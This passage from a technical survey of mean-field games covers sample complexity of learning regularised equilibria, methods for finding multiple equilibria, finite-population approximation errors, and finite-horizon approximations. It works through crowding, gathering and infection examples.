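They then used a simulator, replacing the exact calculations with Q-learning and estimated transition probabilities. The error in the ‖·‖₁ distance first fell as fast as in the exact iteration, then levelled off at about 0.04 with 100 Q-learning steps per round, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.0037 with 10,000. Each round used as many samples of each transition as Q-learning steps. Ten times the data reduced the remaining error by a factor of about √10, as the theory predicts. When the sample sizes grew geometrically from round to round, the error kept falling.

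The test confirms the convergence rates, but the game is easy and its solution is far from the unsmoothed one. Users choose the stable route 47% of the time with a good connection and 48% with a bad one, which is close to choosing at random. The entropy bonus makes up about 80% of the reported average reward of 1.71.

Without smoothing, the cheap route is better at every level of congestion, because the stable route costs 0.30 more and raises the chance of a good connection by at most 0.14, and a good connection is worth about 1.1 more than a bad one. So everybody takes the cheap route, and b follows the map b′ = 0.22 + 0.25b, which is a contraction with a fixed point at 29.3%. Plain iteration would have solved the original game faster than the smoothed one. At the smoothed equilibrium, a user could raise its actual reward from about 0.32 to 0.42 per period by always taking the cheap route.

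### What is proved about learning from samples

Yardim and colleagues prove that mirror ascent finds the regularised equilibrium policy to within ε in on the order of ε⁻² time steps, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier method by Zaman and colleagues takes on the order of ε⁻⁴, and one by Anahtarci and colleagues takes ε^(−4|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. For ε = 0.01 and two actions, these are 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ before constants. The algorithm learns from one continuous run of N agents, which adds an error of order 1/√N, whereas most earlier methods require a simulator that can start from any chosen population. If the agents learn independently, the bound worsens to ε^(−2−a), where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. The results rest on five assumptions: rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, the one-step population map is a contraction for every policy,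 the regulariser is strong enough to make the mirror ascent update a contraction, every action keeps some minimum probability, and agents can reach every state within a fixed time with some minimum probability. The infection game violates the second, and the third means that more data does not reduce the bias from regularisation.

### Finding several equilibria

Contraction proofs apply only to games with one equilibrium. For other games, the simplest check is to restart the algorithm from many populations. In the smoothed gathering game with τ = 0.1, this finds the two outer equilibria, at 10.3% and 89.7%. If two end points both pass the tests, the equilibrium is not unique.

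Agreement between runs doesn't prove that there is only one equilibrium, because iteration misses unstable equilibria. Damping doesn't help here, since the even split is unstable for every λ. Lowering the temperature in stages can instead miss the two stable equilibria, because a run that begins at a high temperature finds the even split first and can stay exactly there as the temperature falls.

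Light uses bisection instead of iteration in games where agents respond to a single aggregate, such as total output. For a guessed value of the aggregate, the algorithm computes the softmax best response, the resulting steady-state population and the aggregate that this population generates. The generated value can't fall below the lowest possible guess or rise above the highest, so the difference between the generated and guessed values changes sign somewhere in between. Bisection finds a point where this difference is zero. Twenty halvings narrow the range to less than a millionth of its original width. The method doesn't require contraction, monotonicity or uniqueness, and a version that learns from simulated data uses the same search.

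In the gathering game, bisection between 0 and 1 finds the unstable even split at its first midpoint, while bisection between 0 and 0.45 finds the equilibrium at 10.3%. An analyst can therefore evaluate the difference on a grid and bisect wherever it changes sign, although this could miss two equilibria that lie between neighbouring grid points.

Light applies the method to capacity competition and quality ladders, and shows that ordinary iteration can fail to converge in these models even though firms respond to only one number. When there are several aggregates, the algorithm searches a grid of simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of aggregates, so the method is consistent with the PPAD-completeness of the general problem.

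Other recent methods also allow several equilibria. Akbaş and colleagues describe an algorithm by Zeng and colleagues that learns an unregularised average-reward equilibrium from a single run, under a structural condition that several equilibria can satisfy. *Bench-MFG* introduces a particle swarm method, in which a group of candidate policies moves towards the policy with the lowest exploitability found so far. Exploitability near zero confirms an approximate equilibrium, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

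A third approach is to fix the starting population and solve a long finite-horizon game. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* shows that such a game can be a contraction at every horizon even when the stationary game is not. As the horizon grows, the solutions converge to the time-varying equilibrium from that starting population. That equilibrium may not approach a steady state, so the analyst still has to take a population and policy from late in the finite-horizon solution, but well before its final periods, and compute their consistency gap and exploitability.

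## Whether the steady state describes a finite population over time

A stationary equilibrium describes an infinite population that is already at its steady state. A real population is finite, the share of agents in each state fluctuates, and the starting distribution is usually away from the steady state. The equilibrium is a good prediction only if the population gets near the steady state and the fluctuations stay small.

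### The game with N agents

With N agents, let μ̂ₜ be the actual share of agents in each state in period t. Rewards and transition probabilities are then r(s,a,μ̂ₜ) and P(s′|s,a,μ̂ₜ). Yardim and colleagues (2024) draw each agent's first state independently from the equilibrium distribution μ\* and let everyone use the equilibrium policy π\*. These policies form a *δ-Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain more than δ in expected discounted reward by changing its own policy.

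The definition considers only policies that depend on the agent's own state. In the crowding game, if the others all flip coins or all stay put, an agent gains nothing by switching to another such policy, whatever the value of N. The others' positions are independent of the agent's own, so it expects half of them to be at its site wherever it goes.

If the rest of the population always stays, an agent who could see the current shares would gain by always targeting the emptier site, because 80% of any imbalance lasts into the next period. The total gain would be about 2.3/√N, or 0.023 with 10,000 agents. Against coin-flippers the agent would gain nothing, because their next positions do not depend on their current ones. Both policies are exact equilibria of the mean-field game, but only the coin flip remains an equilibrium in a finite population whose agents can see the shares.

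### Why the error is of order 1/√N

When transitions depend on the population, errors in the shares can build up over time. Yardim and colleagues bound them under the assumption that the one-step map does not expand distances, so that ‖Γ(μ,π) − Γ(μ′,π)‖₁ ≤ ‖μ − μ′‖₁ for every policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The initial shares are averages of N independent draws, so their expected distance from μ\* is at most 2√(|S|/N), where |S| is the number of states.
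2. Each period adds new sampling noise of at most the same size. The map does not magnify the old error, so after t periods the total is at most 2(t + 1)√(|S|/N).
3. This error changes an agent's reward directly. It also changes the agent's own transition probabilities, and those changes accumulate. After t periods, the agent's distribution over states can be off by an amount of order t²/√N.
4. Weighting these errors by γᵗ and adding them up gives a total of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N.

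The same bound holds for an agent who switches policy, plus a term of order 1/N for the agent's own effect on the shares. Since an agent cannot gain by switching in the mean-field game, its gain from switching in the finite game is at most the sum of the errors for the old and new policies. The mean-field equilibrium is therefore a δ-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with δ of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. If the equilibrium is only approximate, its exploitability adds to δ.

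The factor (1 − γ)⁻³ can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a million agents, the expression equals 1 at γ = 0.9, where an agent can earn at most 10 in total. At γ = 0.99 it equals 1,000, but an agent can earn at most 100, so the bound gives no information.

The error bound is tighter in many games. If transitions don't depend on the population, the accumulated changes in step 3 disappear, and so does one factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the map is a contraction with constant L < 1, earlier errors shrink over time, and 1/(1 − L) replaces one of the factors of 1/(1 − γ).

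*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) had earlier proved, under weaker assumptions, that time-varying equilibrium policies become approximate equilibria of the finite game as N grows. The result requires continuity and some technical conditions, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't determine how many agents are enough. For continuous-time games with a d-dimensional state, Yardim and colleagues cite a rate of N^(−1/(d+4)) by Carmona and Delarue. With a million agents and d = 1, that is about 0.06, compared with 0.001 for 1/√N.

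The approximation is harder to justify when agents plan for the worst transition probabilities. In Wang's robust game with N agents, the worst case can change from period to period and depend on everyone's state and action, whereas the mean-field equilibrium has a single transition kernel. Wang proves that the equilibrium policy works in large populations under additional stability assumptions, and obtains explicit error bounds when the dynamics contract.

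### A game in which the population tips

Without the assumption on the one-step map, convergence can be extremely slow. Yardim and colleagues show this with a game of six states and two actions.

Agents choose between actions A and B in the states Left and Right. The other four states record an agent's side and action for one period, after which the agent returns to Left or Right. Agents therefore alternate between choosing and waiting, and at the steady state half of them are choosing in any period.

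An agent receives its reward while waiting. After A, the reward is proportional to the share of waiting agents who came from its own side. After B, it is proportional to the share who came from the other side. (In both cases the larger of the two shares is the unit, so the best possible reward is always the same.) If a share y of the waiting agents came from Left, each waiting agent goes to Right next with probability

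½ + 3(y − ½),

cut off at 0 and 1. The only equilibrium has equal numbers on both sides, and everyone flips a coin between A and B. Small bonuses rule out other equilibria but otherwise matter little.

An infinite population that starts balanced stays balanced, but in a finite population, random differences triple in every round of two periods, and the majority switches sides each round. With a million agents, about 500,000 choose at the same time, and a typical initial split among them is 50.07% to 49.93%. Ignoring later noise, the larger share then grows to 50.2%, 50.6%, 51.9%, 55.7%, 67.2% and, after 12 periods, 100%.

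From then on, A gives the full reward and B gives nothing. Agents who use the equilibrium policy still choose A or B with equal probability, so they get half the reward on average, while an agent who always chooses A gets all of it.

In their proof, Yardim and colleagues use only the fact that the imbalance is likely to at least double every two periods. It starts at about 1/√N, so it reaches full size after about log₂N periods. The present value of what an agent can gain from then on is proportional to

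γ^(log₂N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

This is larger than 1/√N whenever γ exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table ignores constant factors.

| Rate | Value with a million agents | Agents needed for a value of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| N^(−log₂(1/γ)), γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | About 10¹³ |
| N^(−log₂(1/γ)), γ = 0.99 | 0.82 | About 10¹³⁸ |

As γ approaches 1 with N fixed, the gain stops depending on N, so a large population does not guarantee a good approximation when agents are very patient.

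A single game should show the slow rate at every N, although Yardim and colleagues use an example that changes with N. They make the bonus for the less popular action exponentially small as N grows, which seems unnecessary. The other agents choose A and B with equal probability, so the expected bonus is the same for both actions and doesn't affect the comparison between them.

A similar construction works for a finite horizon of H periods. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, the gain from deviating grows in proportion to H. With 40 periods, 2^H is about a trillion. Yet the finite game is not hard to play well. Yardim and colleagues note that a different policy, constant over time, has an average exploitability per period of at most order (log N)/H. In this example that policy is to choose A every time, but an analyst who solves only the mean-field game would not find it.

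### Two kinds of stability

The six-state population tips even though nobody changes policy, whereas the even split in the gathering game is unstable only when agents revise their policies in response to the current shares. If everyone in the gathering game keeps flipping a coin, the shares stay close to ½ and no agent can gain by deviating. The even split is therefore an exact equilibrium of the finite game, but a population of agents who revise their policies would probably leave it.

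To check the first kind of stability, an analyst can hold π\* fixed and compute the linear response of Γ(μ,π\*) to small changes in μ around μ\* that keep the total population at 1. Small disturbances die out if all the eigenvalues of this response are below 1 in absolute value.

At the infection game's equilibrium, x ≈ 0.171, the single eigenvalue is about 0.94, so random disturbances fade slowly. The infected share fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.84/√N, or 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 agents and 0.84 points with 10,000. Yardim and colleagues' bound does not cover this game because the map expands distances near x = 0, but the fluctuations away from zero still have the usual 1/√N size.

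### Why the infection eventually disappears

The region near zero matters in the very long run. Suppose a population of N agents keeps using the equilibrium policy, under which about 60% of healthy agents go unprotected. In any period, the chance that every infected agent recovers and nobody else catches the infection is at least 0.3^N. This therefore happens eventually with probability 1, and the disease can't return without outside infection.

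Extinction takes a very long time when N is large. If we approximate the fluctuations by Brownian noise, the average time to extinction from 17% infected is roughly 200 periods with 100 agents and more than a billion with 1,000. The average grows exponentially with N, by a factor of about 7 for every 100 additional agents.

The result therefore depends on the order of two limits:

- Fix the number of periods and let N go to infinity. A population that starts at 17.1% infected then stays close to 17.1% throughout.
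- Fix N and let the number of periods go to infinity. The infected share then goes to zero, however large N is.

Discounting makes the first order relevant to agents' decisions. With γ = 0.9, all periods after period 100 together carry less than 0.03% of the current period's weight, so an extinction a billion periods away has almost no effect on the decisions of an agent in a population of 1,000.

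Under the long-run average criterion, the second order applies. In the mean-field equilibrium, 12.5% of agents are infected and about 43% of healthy agents buy protection. In any finite population the infection eventually disappears, but agents who follow the equilibrium policy keep buying protection, at an average cost of 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.086 per period. An agent who never buys protection saves this amount. The saving does not shrink as N grows, so the policy is not an approximate equilibrium in the usual sense, even for large N.

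The infection-free equilibrium, by contrast, is exact in a population of any size, but fragile. If one infected agent joins a large healthy population in which nobody buys protection, the infection has about a 42% chance of dying out. Otherwise it spreads until agents start to protect themselves.

With the 0.01 outside risk added, the limits no longer conflict. The infected share can still reach zero occasionally, but it doesn't stay there. A large population using the equilibrium policy spends nearly all its time close to 15.5% infected, whatever its initial state. I would therefore include a small outside risk in any model of a disease that is supposed to persist.

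### Starting away from the steady state

Even an infinite population may never reach its steady state. In the two-site game with perfect aim, for example, if everyone always switches sites, the two sites swap populations forever unless they start with equal shares.

These cycles depend on everyone moving at the same moment. Elokda and colleagues also study an asynchronous model, which they argue is more natural for large populations. In this model, each agent acts when its own random clock rings. If each clock rings once per unit of time on average, the share at site 1 approaches 50% continuously. Starting from 90%, it falls to about 55% after one unit of time.

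Cycles can also come from agents' decisions. Suppose half the agents in the infection game start infected, and healthy agents treat the current infected share as permanent. Healthy agents all buy protection until the share falls below 17.1%, then all stop until it rises above that level. The share goes from 50% to 35%, 24.5%, 17.15% and 12%, then keeps moving between about 12% and 20%. The share would have settled at 17.1% if the agents had used the equilibrium policy from the start, but that policy was not a best response to the shares they saw.

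The population follows a different path if agents correctly predict next period's shares. Suppose 90% of agents start at site 1 in the crowding game. If they all expected site 1 to be the more crowded site next period, nobody would target it and it would be the less crowded one. The only consistent prediction is an even split, so the population reaches the steady state after one period and stays there.

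Foresight does not guarantee convergence in the gathering game. Agents want to go wherever they expect the others to go, so any sequence of sites gives a time-varying equilibrium, including one that alternates between two sites forever.

### When a long game approaches the stationary one

The difference between the crowding and gathering games reflects a more general pattern. When monotonicity holds, time-varying equilibria often adjust at first, stay near the steady state for most of a long horizon, and then move away from it near the end. In the infection game, for example, nobody chooses protection in the last period because the benefit would come too late.

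Graber and colleagues prove a result of this type in continuous time for games without discounting. Under monotonicity, and for quadratic steering costs of a particular form, the time average of the finite-horizon solutions converges to the long-run average-cost equilibrium as the horizon grows. This average gives little weight to the start and end of the horizon.

In their 2025 paper on finite-horizon approximation, Aydın, Başar and Saldi separate two questions about discounted discrete-time games: whether finite-horizon solutions approach an infinite-horizon equilibrium path, and whether that path approaches a steady state.

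With compact states and actions and suitable continuity, any limit of finite-horizon equilibria is an equilibrium path of the infinite-horizon game, even if the game has several equilibria and no contraction property holds. Convergence of that path to a stationary equilibrium requires stronger conditions, because the path can oscillate forever. If a stationary equilibrium is a limit point of the path, finite-horizon solutions can still approximate it, but only at suitably chosen dates.

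The paper obtains stronger results for regularised games with weak feedback. Let B bound the direct effect of one period's population on the next. Let κγᵏ bound the effect through agents' decisions of a change in the population k periods ahead. In a stationary game a change in the population is permanent, so all these effects add up, and the contraction condition is

B + κ/(1 − γ) < 1.

For a finite horizon of any length, it is enough that

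√γ · [√(B + κ) + √κ] < 1.

With γ = 0.9833, B = 0.6 and κ = 0.01, the left-hand side of the first condition is about 1.20, so the condition for the stationary game fails. The left-hand side of the second is about 0.87, so every finite-horizon game is a contraction.

The second condition is weaker because the distance between two paths can weight periods unequally, as in the finite-horizon result for several populations. In this example, the best weights grow by about 11% each period. Over an infinite horizon, those weights would make the distance between two different steady states infinite.

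Under a condition between these two, each starting distribution has exactly one infinite-horizon equilibrium path, and the finite-horizon solutions converge to it. With further restrictions on the Lipschitz constants, the paper bounds the distances between the finite-horizon, infinite-horizon and stationary equilibria by amounts that shrink exponentially with time. An analyst can then approximate the steady state with a long finite-horizon solution and bound the error.

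Conversely, *A Probabilistic Approach to Discounted Infinite Horizon and Invariant Mean Field Games* proves that an infinite-horizon equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the same game stopped at a late date. In discrete time, this holds because stopping after T periods removes rewards worth at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) times the range of one-period rewards, so an agent can't gain more than this by deviating. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, the bound is about 5% of that range. If a population starts at μ\* and uses the stationary policy in a long finite game, each agent can therefore gain very little by deviating, even though the exact finite-horizon equilibrium departs from the steady state near the end.
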